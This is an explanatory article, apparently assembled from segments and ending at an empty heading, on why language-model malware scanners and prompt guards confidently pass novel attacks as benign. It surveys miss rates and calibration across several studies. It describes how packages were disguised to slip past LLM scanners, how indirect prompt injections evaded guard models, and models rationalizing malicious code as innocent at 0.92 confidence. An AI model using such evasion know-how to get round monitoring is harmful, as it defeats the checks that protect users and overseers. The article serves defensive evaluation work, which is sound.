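# Overconfident verdicts on unfamiliar inputs: why language models pass new attacks as benign, and how to measure it

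## What does it mean for a language model to judge an unfamiliar input?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of the work of antivirus programs and security analysts. They read a program file, software package or message and return a verdict, which is a label such as "benign" or "malicious", often with a confidence level. An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when it comes from a different distribution than the data the model learned from. New attacks are often unfamiliar in this sense, and they get through when the model wrongly labels them "benign".

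A scanner that watches a public registry where programmers share code might pass each new package to a model and get back "benign, 0.92". In *Nothing to Declare*, Rizzo and Ropek (2026) got this result from Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost Anthropic model, for a package they had built to steal credentials, although the same model flagged their four other malicious packages. Whether the 0.92 should have reassured anyone depends on how the system produced it.

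### How a model comes to give a verdict

The simplest way to have a language model judge an input is to prompt it. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) gave four general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the code of Windows programs and told them to look for suspicious functions and patterns, then answer "True" for malware or "False" otherwise. None of the models had been trained for this task.

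The models read reconstructed code, though, rather than the programs themselves. Many language models cannot process a compiled app directly, as *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) notes, so a decompiler (a tool that reconstructs readable code from machine code) has to run first. One 187 KB file in Chawla and Prasad's collection grew to about 2.5 MB of text, and because of such growth they could use only about 240 of their 428 older malware samples. A model's verdict on a compiled file therefore depends on the decompiler's output, and is possible only when that output is short enough for the model to process.

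Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples of the task. Chawla and Prasad fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 files, half of them malware, all from a collection dating to 2017. The resulting model was trained first on a vast, general dataset and then on this tiny, specific one, and an input can be new relative to either.

A guard model is usually a fine-tuned classifier too, but one that screens what goes into or comes out of another model. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard as a model that started as a fine-tuned Llama 2 and labels both users' prompts and the other model's responses against a fixed list of risks. Guard models check for harmful requests and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Some also check for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model processes and meant to redirect it from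 its task.

Finally, a model running as an agent can gather evidence by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step. In Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the agent decompiles a file, summarises its functions one by one, and logs the evidence behind its final verdict. In *CHASE*, Toda and Mori (2026) split the work on Python packages between a supervising model that plans and smaller models that decode code or look up web addresses. More evidence helps, but the final verdict is still a judgement call. Microsoft points out that malware classification has no computable validator, meaning no program can check the verdict the way a test suite checks code.

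### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose a detector judges 100 packages, ten of which are attacks. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | Verdict "malicious" | Verdict "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 7 detections | 3 misses | 10 |
| Harmless packages | 5 false alarms | 85 correct | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

A miss, or false negative, is an attack labeled benign. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless input labeled malicious. This detector has a recall of 70% (it catches seven attacks in ten) and a precision of 58% (seven of its twelve alerts are actual attacks).

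Many detectors compute a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold may turn some of the three misses into detections, but it also turns some of the 85 harmless packages into false alarms. The right setting depends on who reads the alerts. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tuned a single package detector for two users. For the maintainers of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, it allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which came to two false alarms a day over 91,949 packages in 37 days. For a company watching only 1,596 packages, it allowed a rate of 10%, which still produced only 1.24 false alarms a day. A frozen threshold is set on one dataset and then applied unchanged to others.

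The base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks, matters just as much. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) estimate that PyPI has roughly 73 benign packages for each malicious one, but they used a ten-to-one ratio in their test set to save computation. At 73 to one, the detector in the table would have the same recall and false-alarm rate, but only about one in seven of its alerts would be correct.

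A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence are right. Suppose the detector gives every benign verdict a confidence of 0.97. Of its 88 benign verdicts, 85 are correct, or about 97%, so those verdicts are almost perfectly calibrated. But the other three are attacks, out of ten attacks in total, that the detector passed at 0.97. Each is a confident false negative, an attack to which the model assigns a high probability of being benign. Most packages judged benign are harmless, so a good average over all of them gives very little information about the attacks among them.

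### Where the number comes from

One source of confidence is token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. When the model is asked whether a prompt is unsafe, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token can be used as a score. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that Google's guard model ShieldGemma gets its label by comparing the two, whereas for Llama Guard 3 and several others in the same comparison, only the written label was read. If "No" has 0.69 and "Yes" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, rescaling to the two answers gives 0.92 for "No". If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the answer also depends on that reasoning, so a high probability for "benign" after a paragraph arguing that a package is harmless is hardly independent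 support for the verdict.

Stated confidence is a number the model generates as part of its written answer. *MalCVE* (2025), a system for Java malware, prompts a model to label a file benign or malicious and to add a confidence score and a rationale. Nothing in the procedure ties the score to the token probabilities, or to how often the model is right when it writes that number. The 0.92 in the opening case is probably a stated confidence too, since Rizzo and Ropek's scanner prompted the model for a written verdict with reasoning.

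One can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If nine answers in ten are "benign", agreement is 0.9. This only works with some randomness in the sampling, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the answers come out much the same and their agreement is worthless as evidence. Ryan and colleagues tested a related method, self-consistency, in which the model produces several lines of reasoning and the most frequent final answer is used. Measuring agreement can detect when a model wavers between answers, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may well give the same wrong answer every time.

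A model's confidence in its verdict on one package could be 0.99 by token probability, 0.92 by the model's written estimate, and ten out of ten by agreement among repeated answers, and all three could be wrong. None of them measures how closely the input resembles anything in the training data.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code and behaviour. The mildest form of novelty is a new variant of a known family. Its details have changed, but it still does what earlier versions did, so much of what a model learned from them can still apply.

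A new kind of attack does something, or uses a method, that no training example shows, so the model has to rely on its general grasp of code or language. Chawla and Prasad's fine-tuned Gemini came close to this situation. All the malware in the 2017 collection consisted of backdoors, programs that let an outsider into a machine, while the 2025 samples they tested it on included password stealers and cryptocurrency miners. But Gemini's general training may have included plenty of writing about stealers and miners, so they may not have been entirely new to it.

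An input can also be unfamiliar because a known attack appears in a new setting. A detector may have learned to spot an attack that a user types into a chat window, and later receive much the same attack inside an email that an assistant reads on the user's behalf. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports cases in which three released detectors classified such indirect injections as benign with near certainty.

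An adversary can also shape an input to get the verdict they want, which can make distance from the training data misleading. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), a paper on image recognition, distinguishes "fooling" images from adversarial ones. Fooling images look like nothing in particular to a person, yet a network assigns them to some class with high confidence. Adversarial images look just like a training example but still get the wrong label. An attacker who wants a benign verdict has every reason to aim for the second effect by making the attack look familiar. A check for odd-looking inputs won't necessarily catch it. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that their own method, which rejects inputs far from the known classes, fails when an adversarial image imitates a closely related class.

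These kinds overlap. The package in the opening case had an old purpose, credential theft, and its makers had chosen its presentation to look legitimate.

### Unfamiliar to which training data?

Checking a small classifier's training set shows whether an input is new to it. For a large language model, this often can't be determined. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, gives three reasons: companies keep the training data private, the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and training runs in several phases, so it isn't clear which phase defines "in distribution". For example, a 2025 password stealer is new relative to the 200 files Chawla and Prasad used for fine-tuning, but an outsider can't tell whether it is new relative to everything Google trained Gemini on beforehand.

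Dates help somewhat in judging whether an input is unfamiliar to a model. A file created after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, can't have been in those data, but similar older files can. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. For example, Toda and Mori's agent caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages. They drew the harmless packages from new uploads of July to September 2025, but the malicious ones from a public registry of known malware, some of which may have been in the training data of the underlying Qwen3 models. The result shows that the agent can detect known malware, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar malware.

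Researchers who need to be certain that an input is unfamiliar tend to use models whose training data they know. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds typos, which are essentially absent from its training data. *OODBench* (2026) restricts its check to models with transparent training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares its test sets with the data used to train its guard model, which is sensible but can't account for what an underlying base model learned earlier. For the large commercial models, "unfamiliar" can usually mean only that an input is probably unlike the training data in some respect that one can name.

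### Closed sets, and "benign" as the label for everything else

Most classifiers rest on what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption, that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A closed-set classifier has a fixed list of labels and must give one of them to every input. Bendale and Boult show a picture of rocks that a network files under "baseball". The usual last step of such a network, the softmax, turns a raw score $v_i$ for each label into a probability:

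$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

The probabilities have to add up to one, so with two labels they depend only on the gap between the scores, and the output can't show that neither label fits. Scores of 9 for "benign" and 6 for "malicious" give "benign" a probability of 0.95, and so do scores of 1 and −2.

In open-set recognition, a system sorts inputs from the classes it knows and can reject the rest as unknown. Bendale and Boult observe that training it with an extra "other" class covers only the unknowns that somebody thought to collect, and nobody can collect them all. They also found that rejecting low-confidence answers is a weak solution, because only a small fraction of unknown images get low probabilities for every known class.

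The analogy with malware isn't exact. Rocks are neither a baseball nor a shark, but every package either is an attack or isn't, so the right label is always on the list. "Unknown" would describe the evidence rather than the package. A language model could still abstain by writing "unknown" or "inconclusive". When it can't, the restriction comes mostly from its instructions and the software around it. Chawla and Prasad's prompt, for example, permits only "True" or "False".

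The steps in that prompt are to search for suspicious functions, apply malware rules, and answer "False", meaning benign, if the file isn't identified as malware. No step lists signs that a file is harmless. "Benign" is therefore the default label for any file with no recognised sign of attack, including attacks whose signs the model doesn't recognise.

The same pattern appears in code that reads a model's output. *DecipherGuard* (2025) counts a prompt as unsafe only if the word "unsafe" appears in the first line of Llama Guard's answer, so a garbled answer would pass the prompt as safe. Datadog runs a lightweight first check for anything suspicious in proposed code changes, and if the result is "benign", the deeper second check never runs.

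Adding review as a third outcome doesn't necessarily fix this. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language models, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43, sends it for review when its most probable label has 0.55 or less, and otherwise allows it. It would allow an attack that the classifier scores at 0.90 safe and 0.05 unsafe, because it sends prompts for review only when the classifier's confidence is low.

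There are decent reasons to let "benign" cover every input in which a model finds nothing malicious, since most inputs are harmless and no finite checklist proves that a program is. This default doesn't make models lenient in general either. Ryan and colleagues found that their 13 models caught most malicious packages and frequently flagged safe ones. But the label doesn't distinguish evidence that an input is safe from a lack of evidence that it is harmful, and some older security tools do. VirusTotal's *File Analyses*, the documentation of a service that collects results from many antivirus engines, reserves "harmless" for files an engine judges not malicious and uses "undetected" where the engine gives no opinion. OPSWAT's *Report Verdict* is stricter and calls a file "Benign" only if there is evidence that it is safe, such as a match with a list of known good software or a valid certificate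 from a reputable vendor. A file that merely shows no capability typical of malware gets "No Threat", and one that the scanner couldn't analyse gets "Unknown". On that scale, a package that a language model labels "benign, 0.92" without such evidence would get "No Threat" at best.

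## How often do language models pass new malware as benign, and how sure are they?

Published miss rates for language models that judge malware run from about 3% to 74%, excluding tests on only a handful of files. The lowest rate is for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which read records of what Windows programs from 2019 and 2020 did when they ran. The highest is for Microsoft's Project Ire, which was tested on recent files that none of the company's other automated tools could classify. The two tests differ in the age of the malware, what the model read and how the researchers picked the files, so novelty alone can't account for the gap. Confidence figures are scarcer, and only Rizzo and Ropek, who tested five packages they had made, published one for every verdict on an attack.

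### Malware newer than the training data

Chawla and Prasad first tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models, all without fine-tuning, on their 2017 collection of Windows programs. They then fine-tuned Gemini, the most accurate of the four, and tested both the tuned and untuned versions on programs from 2025. The newer set had 28 harmless files and 120 malicious files from 49 families. The malicious files were all new submissions to MalwareBazaar, a public repository. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, on features of 1,200 of the older files. The counts in the table are theirs, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

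| Model | Test files from | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2017 | 91 of 355 (26%) | 52 of 364 (14%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2017 | 63 of 240 (26%) | 144 of 308 (47%) |
| Codestral | 2017 | 65 of 234 (28%) | 104 of 169 (62%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2017 | 36 of 240 (15%) | 260 of 330 (79%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 49 of 120 (41%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 2025 | 19 of 120 (16%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
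| XGBoost | 2025 | 14 of 120 (12%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |

Llama flagged about four in five of the 2017 files whether or not they were malicious, so its low miss rate is not evidence that it could tell malware from benign files.

Untuned Gemini missed 26% of the 2017 malware and 41% of the 2025 malware. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide in samples of this size, so the difference is probably real. But the age of the files may not be the cause, because the two sets also contained different types of malware. The old malware was all backdoors, while 24 of the 120 newer files were a single password stealer, LummaStealer. If Gemini detects stealers less reliably than backdoors, it would show the same drop even if all the files dated from the same year.

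Chawla and Prasad found that tuning Gemini on 200 old files cut its misses on 2025 malware from 49 to 19. They write in their abstract that the fine-tuned model's performance "degrades notably" on newer malware, but they published no score for that model on 2017 files, so their results don't establish a decline.

Tuning may have taught Gemini something general about malicious code, or it may just have made the model more likely to answer "True". The second effect would also cause more false alarms, and these rose from four to six. But two extra errors among only 28 harmless files are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since Chawla and Prasad deliberately chose drivers and low-level utilities that behave somewhat like malware.

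The comparison with XGBoost is even less reliable, because the study's figures conflict. Chawla and Prasad conclude that the fine-tuned Gemini beat XGBoost on the 2025 files, with 83.2% accuracy against 74.3%. But by their own counts, XGBoost got 130 of 148 verdicts right (88%) and had five fewer misses than Gemini. One set of figures must be wrong. Until somebody corrects it, the study can't show that a language model handles new malware better than a conventional classifier.

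Android apps pose a different difficulty, because an app can contain thousands of harmless pieces of code around a small malicious part. In *LAMD*, Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the decompiled code of an app that commits text-message fraud. The model classified the code as benign, mistaking it for part of a harmless programming library. When they gave it only selected extracts of the same app, it correctly identified malware. This is a single case, but only the input changed between the two tests.

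The system, LAMD, uses a program with fixed rules to choose those extracts. The program searches the app for calls to a list of sensitive functions, such as those that read the phone's identity number or send a text message. It then traces back from each call to the instructions that affect it and discards the rest. GPT-4o-mini summarises each remaining function, uses the summaries to work out what each sensitive call is for, and gives a verdict on the whole app. To catch invented summaries, the system also has the model name the variables that feed into the call, and revise the summary if it gets fewer than 95% of them right.

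Qian and colleagues tested the system on 9,046 apps that first appeared between May 2020 and December 2023, about a tenth of them malicious. They split the apps by date into three sets, and the system missed 8.4%, 7.8% and 8.5% of the malware in them. The share missed by Drebin, a conventional detector trained on earlier apps, rose from 24% to 37% over the same sets. Without the tiered reasoning, GPT-4o-mini missed more, between 11% and 15%.

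The miss rate stayed flat over three and a half years, but this may not show resistance to new malware. GPT-4o-mini's knowledge cutoff is October 2023, so nearly all of these apps could have left traces in its training data, if only through security companies' write-ups. Qian and colleagues saw this problem and ran a further test on 60 apps from November and December 2023. Seven of them were malicious, and the system missed one.

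The published miss rate for this test, 14.29%, therefore reflects one missed app out of seven. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from under 1% to about 58%. The conventional detectors in the same comparison were tested on different apps, from May and June 2020, which were new to them just as apps from late 2023 were new to GPT-4o-mini. Testing each detector on apps that are new to it is fair, but seven malicious apps are too few for a reliable comparison.

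Two features of the design also limit how new the malware could be. Qian and colleagues counted an app as malicious when more than four of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it, so the malicious set contains only malware that other tools could already detect. If those engines had missed an attack, the dataset would label it benign, and the model would be scored as correct for passing it. The extracts also start from a fixed list of sensitive calls, so the model has nothing to analyse in an app that makes none of them. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such apps need separate treatment.

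In August 2025, Microsoft published two evaluations of Project Ire, its reverse-engineering agent. The first used public Windows drivers, with malicious ones from a database of drivers that attackers are known to use and harmless ones from Windows Update. The second is the largest test on files that appeared after the cutoff of the language models being tested. Its nearly 4,000 files were waiting for human experts because no automated system at Microsoft could classify them.

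| | Public drivers | Unclassified recent files |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Miss rate | 17% | 74% |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 4% |

Precision barely suffered, and Microsoft stresses that nearly nine in ten of the files the agent flagged really were malicious. For the "benign" verdicts the picture is much bleaker, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If $P$ is the precision, $R$ the recall, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of files that are attacks, then

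$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{P}{1-P}\cdot\frac{F}{R} = \frac{0.89}{0.11}\cdot\frac{0.04}{0.26} \approx 1.24$$

So about 55% of the 4,000 files, or some 2,200, were malicious, and the agent missed around 1,600 of them. If every file got one of the two verdicts, roughly half of the files it labelled benign were malware. The same calculation for the drivers gives about one in six. On the harder files, then, a "malicious" verdict was still informative, but a "benign" verdict barely lowered the probability that a file was malware.

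The fall from 0.83 to 0.26 can't be attributed to novelty alone. Microsoft's other tools had already failed on the recent files, and whatever caused that (heavy disguise, say, or behaviour that is suspicious but not decisive) may well have made the agent fail too. The drivers came from well-known public sources, so the language models could have read about them. To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, Microsoft would need a random sample of recent files, or a set of files from before the cutoff that its other tools had failed on, and it has published neither.

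Project Ire can also recognise malware that simple matching against known samples would miss. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a variant of a Windows backdoor that works like the publicly documented version but shares none of its indicators of compromise (the file fingerprints, addresses and similar traces that defenders search for). The agent analysed the file function by function, without help, and identified it from its behaviour. This is good evidence that a model can catch an unfamiliar variant, but we can't estimate the miss rate from one success chosen for publication.

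The agent's safeguards are also better suited to catching false alarms than misses. A validator tool compares the claims in the agent's report with its log of evidence. In one case Microsoft describes, the tool flagged the agent's unsupported claim that a function was a defence against debugging. If the agent overlooks a malicious function, the validator may have no claim to check.

### Rules that describe what malware does

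Conventional detectors go stale as malware changes, a problem that researchers call concept drift. Ma, Shen and colleagues, in *Concept Drifts, Detector Evolves*, measured it by training three Android detectors on apps released in 2020 and testing them on apps from the following five years. They used the F1 score, which combines detections ($TP$), false alarms ($FP$) and misses ($FN$) into one number between 0 and 1:

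$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The detectors' F1 fell by about 0.1 late in the first year and by 0.3 on average after the second. Ma and colleagues' remedy uses a language model, but mainly to read reports and look up the labels of similar known apps, so we can learn little from it about a model's own judgement of new malware.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and Jiang (2026) used a language model to write rules for detecting malware. They took Windows malware from BODMAS, a public dataset that records when each file first appeared, and collected reports of what the files did in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspect programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview read the reports for 4,307 malicious files from the first month, September 2019, and wrote 13,998 rules to detect the files' malicious behaviour. Saul and colleagues then discarded every rule that failed to match its own source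 file, flagged any harmless program in a validation set, crashed or ran too slowly, which left 8,648.

Many of the surviving rules described the same behaviour, so Saul and colleagues grouped them into clusters. In the version they compared with a conventional detector, a file that matches no rule is labelled benign, and one that matches more than six clusters is labelled malicious. For files in between, Gemini reads the report and decides. The conventional detector was a set of decision trees trained on static features, which are properties of the file itself, such as its size, imported functions and byte frequencies. Both systems learned only from the first month's data and were tested on the next twelve months. The miss rates in the first and last test months were as follows.

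| | Known families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules, October 2019 | 5.4% | 24.1% |
| Static features, October 2019 | 3.6% | 50.3% |
| Behaviour rules, September 2020 | 3.4% | 16.8% |
| Static features, September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% |

On families that had appeared in the training month, the static detector at first missed slightly fewer malicious files than the rules, but it became much worse from July 2020, while the rules missed between 3% and 7% throughout. On new families, the rules missed fewer files in 11 of the 12 months, and the two systems were almost level in the other, May 2020.

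A plausible reason is that malware authors can easily change a file's static features, even by accident, but a program that steals passwords still has to access them. One example in *Trident* is a file from the family "fynloski", which first appeared in the dataset four months after training. The static detector gave the file a score of 0.36, where 1 is certain malware, and passed it as benign. The rules caught it because it behaved like three older families. Malware that behaves in a new way would be a harder test for the rules, but BODMAS doesn't label which families do.

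Even so, the rules still missed between 5% and 26% of the malware from new families, depending on the month. Saul and colleagues found that most of the missed files had very short sandbox reports. Some of the malware had crashed, and some had probably detected the sandbox and done nothing. No rule matches an empty report, so such files pass as benign. The full Trident system reduces the problem by taking a majority vote between the static detector, the rules and Gemini. It missed 3.6% of malware on average, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%.

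Saul and colleagues also tried the simplest approach, giving Gemini a sandbox report and asking for a verdict. Gemini caught 481 of 500 malicious files and passed 16 as benign. It gave no verdict on the other three because Google's content filter blocked the requests. A system that treated a blocked request as "nothing found" would miss those three as well. False alarms were the more pressing problem in this test, with Gemini flagging 44 of 500 harmless files as malicious.

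This malware was probably not very new to Gemini. BODMAS came out years before the model's knowledge cutoff, so Gemini's training data may have covered families that were new to the decision trees and to the rules Gemini wrote. Saul and colleagues gave it no web access, and they found no sign in several dozen of its answers that it had memorised the labels of particular files. Such memorisation is therefore unlikely, but training on text about the malware of 2020 could still have helped Gemini write better rules from the malware of 2019 than it could have written without that text.

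### Malicious Python packages: the verdict and the reasons for it

A model could also reach correct verdicts for poor reasons, then fail when an attack lacks the signs it relies on. *Mind the Gap* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving 13 models two separate tasks, deciding whether a Python package was malicious and naming the malicious indicators in it. The models chose from a list of 47 indicators, such as "shell command execution" or "typosquatting" (using a name easily mistaken for a popular package's). The paper appears to be another version of the benchmark in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, which has the same lead author, number of models and ratio of harmless to malicious packages.

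On the first task, GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 of 0.99, the next best model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.77, and the mean over all 13 models was 0.57. These figures are uncertain because, to save computation, Ryan and colleagues took the package verdicts from a sample of 93 harmless packages and only ten malicious ones, out of the 4,070 in the collection. Even a model that caught all ten could have a true miss rate of up to about 30%.

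F1 also doesn't measure how many attacks a model missed, because misses and false alarms lower it equally. With ten attacks in the sample, an F1 of 0.95 can mean either one miss or one false alarm. A model that flagged all 103 packages would score 0.18. Most of the models scored about that when the prompt included worked examples, so false alarms probably account for much of the low average.

An F1 score of zero means that the model caught none of the ten attacks. At temperature zero, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 Coder scored 0.80 and 0.92 with a plain prompt, but both scored zero on the same packages when the prompt asked for several lines of reasoning and a majority answer. Ryan and colleagues attribute the drop to sensitivity to the prompt. F1 doesn't show whether the models labelled every attack benign or failed to give a usable answer.

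The packages were also unusually short. To fit the models' limits, Ryan and colleagues chose the shortest harmless packages with at least 20 lines of code, the longest of which had 260. The median malicious package had 36 lines, which leaves little room to hide an attack. All the malicious packages came from an existing research dataset, so GPT-4.1's near-perfect score shows that it can recognise short examples of known malware, but not how well it would detect a new attack inside a large package.

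On the second task, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.99 to 0.44, and the mean score across all the models fell from 0.56 to 0.35. Ryan and colleagues see this as a sign that models flag packages on surface features without following what the code does. The drop alone is weak support for that, since picking the right labels from a list of 47 is harder than answering yes or no, and people could disagree about when some of the labels apply, such as "suspicious author identity".

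The indicators that the models failed to name are better evidence. On average, the models scored 0.52 for shell command execution and 0.48 for dynamic evaluation (running text as code), both of which involve a few telltale function names. They scored 0.05 for code that runs as soon as a program imports the package, and 0.03 for importing modules dynamically, where harmless packages use the same functions. No model ever named cryptocurrency wallet theft.

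A model can overlook all of these and still give the right verdict, because the malicious packages contain eight annotated indicators on average and one recognisable indicator may be enough. The worry is that an unfamiliar attack might contain only indicators of the kind that models overlook. The benchmark doesn't separate out such packages, so it can't show how often models would pass them. Rizzo and Ropek deliberately built something similar.

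### The confidence behind a wrong "benign"

Misses at 0.55 and 0.95 confidence call for different responses, because a person might review the first but would almost never see the second. Most of the studies don't distinguish between them. Chawla and Prasad allowed only "True" or "False" as answers. Qian and colleagues and Microsoft published error rates without confidence scores, as did Saul and colleagues for Gemini's direct verdicts.

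The number of clusters a file matches under the rules in *Trident* is a rough substitute for a confidence score. Of the files that matched one cluster, 439 were harmless and 1,463 malicious, so a match was wrong about 23% of the time. Of those that matched six, three were harmless and 1,122 malicious. But the count measures confidence only in malicious verdicts. A file that matches nothing is labelled benign, with no way to tell whether it came close to matching or had an empty report.

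Ryan and colleagues looked briefly at stated confidence. They read 100 of Llama 3.3 70B's answers about indicators and judged the reasoning correct in 83, partly correct in six and wrong in 11. The model had given confidences of 0.95 and 0.99 to obvious signs such as hidden windows and reverse shells (programs that give an outsider a command line on the victim's machine), and of 0.4 and 0.5 to weak ones such as a generic email address. This is encouraging, but these confidences are a few hand-picked examples from one model, and they concern things it had flagged, so they don't show how confident a model is when it misses an attack.

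Rizzo and Ropek work at Panther, a security company that scans new packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. For their test, they wrote five malicious programs, compiled them, and disguised the text inside that would have revealed their purpose. They then put each program in a package with clean code, a plausible description and professional-looking documentation.

Each model got the scanner's usual input, including the results of two automated tools that look for suspicious patterns, an analysis of the compiled file and a list of the package's contents. Each model could request up to five more files in each of three rounds before giving its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 14B and Llama 3.1 405B judged all five packages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about three times as much per scan as Haiku, served as a baseline and judged only the package that Rizzo and Ropek considered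 the most ambiguous.

| What the package does | Haiku 4.5 | Mistral Small 3 14B | Llama 3.1 405B | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals credentials | Benign 0.92 | Suspicious 0.85 | Benign 0.95 | Malicious 0.95 |
| Installs further malware | Malicious 0.92 | Suspicious 0.85 | Benign 0.95 | Not tested |
| Opens a reverse shell | Malicious 0.92 | Suspicious 0.85 | Benign 0.95 | Not tested |
| Mines cryptocurrency | Malicious 0.92 | Suspicious 0.85 | Benign 0.95 | Not tested |
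| Keeps itself on the machine | Malicious 0.92 | Suspicious 0.85 | Benign 0.95 | Not tested |

Rizzo and Ropek describe this as a failure rate of 73%, because 11 of the 15 verdicts from the three main models were not "malicious". Six of those 11 were "benign", five from Llama and one from Haiku. The other five were "suspicious", all from Mistral, and a company could choose to treat that verdict as an alarm. If only "benign" verdicts count as misses, the miss rate was 40% overall, 20% for Haiku, zero for Mistral and 100% for Llama.

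The models stated a confidence of 0.92 or 0.95 in all six misses. A worse problem is that, on these packages, each model stated the same confidence in every verdict, regardless of the evidence. Haiku gave 0.92 to its four correct verdicts and its one wrong one, Llama gave 0.95 to five wrong ones, and Mistral gave 0.85 every time. No cut-off would have sent Haiku's mistake to a human reviewer without also sending its correct detections. Accepting only verdicts above 0.93 would have discarded all of Haiku's and kept all of Llama's.

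Rizzo and Ropek sort the failures into three patterns. They call Haiku's single miss rationalization, in which a model builds a coherent innocent story from ambiguous evidence. The package was presented as a system-monitoring tool, and such a tool could plausibly perform every operation listed in the analysis, such as reading files and connecting to a network. In its written reasoning, Haiku focused on the installation script, which it correctly described as standard, and it recommended adding the package to a list of trusted software. Haiku flagged the other four packages, where some of the operations were harder to explain innocently.

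Llama showed the dismissal pattern. Its answers averaged about 280 tokens, accepted the package's description of itself and contained no real analysis of the compiled file, even where the listed operations were blatant. Llama's dismissals came with a confidence of 0.95, higher than the 0.92 for Haiku's rationalization. Rizzo and Ropek, who report these figures, nevertheless call rationalization the most dangerous pattern, claiming that it produces the highest confidence in wrong verdicts. A better reason to fear rationalization is that a reviewer might well accept Haiku's explanation, but would more easily distrust a few lines that ignore the evidence.

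Mistral hedged, labelling every package "suspicious" and none "malicious", even when the signs were plain. Rizzo and Ropek object that a label which doesn't vary adds no information to what the pattern-matching tools had already supplied. This may be too harsh or too kind, depending on how Mistral labels ordinary packages. "Suspicious" is a useful warning if Mistral calls those benign, but worthless if it calls everything suspicious. Rizzo and Ropek scanned legitimate packages only in a later configuration, with extra evidence in the prompt that also changed Haiku's verdict on the credential stealer to "malicious". The original setup therefore has no harmless packages to compare with, which also limits what can be concluded from Haiku's four detections and Llama's five misses.

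A majority vote among the three main models would have missed the credential stealer, because two of them called it benign. On the other four packages, the three models gave three different answers.

Rizzo and Ropek link the three patterns to tiers of model capability, but they tested only one model in each tier, so the effect of the tier can't be separated from that of the particular model. Size didn't help, as the largest open model they could find did worst. Sonnet 4.6 got the credential stealer right by working out the disguised text from the machine code. It did this only once, on one package, but the result suggests that a more capable model can sometimes recognize malware despite its packaging.

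Other limits also make the test's percentages hard to apply to real attacks. The five hand-made packages aren't a representative sample, and their makers designed them to slip past this sort of scanner. Rizzo and Ropek scanned each package once per model in each configuration, so a second run might have changed some verdicts. Their white paper supports a talk proposal for Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference, and the company behind the paper has an interest in showing both the problem and its remedy. The main models were cheap or, in Llama's case, from 2024. Neither this test nor any of the others covers a model released since mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

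The test shows that a model in a realistic pipeline can confidently pass malware as benign even when it has the relevant evidence. How often this happens in practice is unknown. Panther's scanner found 565 malicious packages on npm between November 2025 and January 2026, and most of its detections were programs that steal information, the same kind of attack that Haiku passed. That count leaves out the attacks that the scanner labelled benign, which would be discovered only if somebody else found them.

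## Do detectors of malicious prompts miss new attacks in the same way?

Most of the malware studies recorded only whether a verdict was right. Detectors of malicious prompts usually return a probability, so researchers can also measure a detector's confidence in each miss. In many of these misses, that confidence is higher than Haiku's 0.92 for the credential stealer. But prompt detectors catch some kinds of attack they weren't tuned on, and some of their misses come from a badly placed threshold rather than an inability to recognise the attack.

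### One threshold, several kinds of attack

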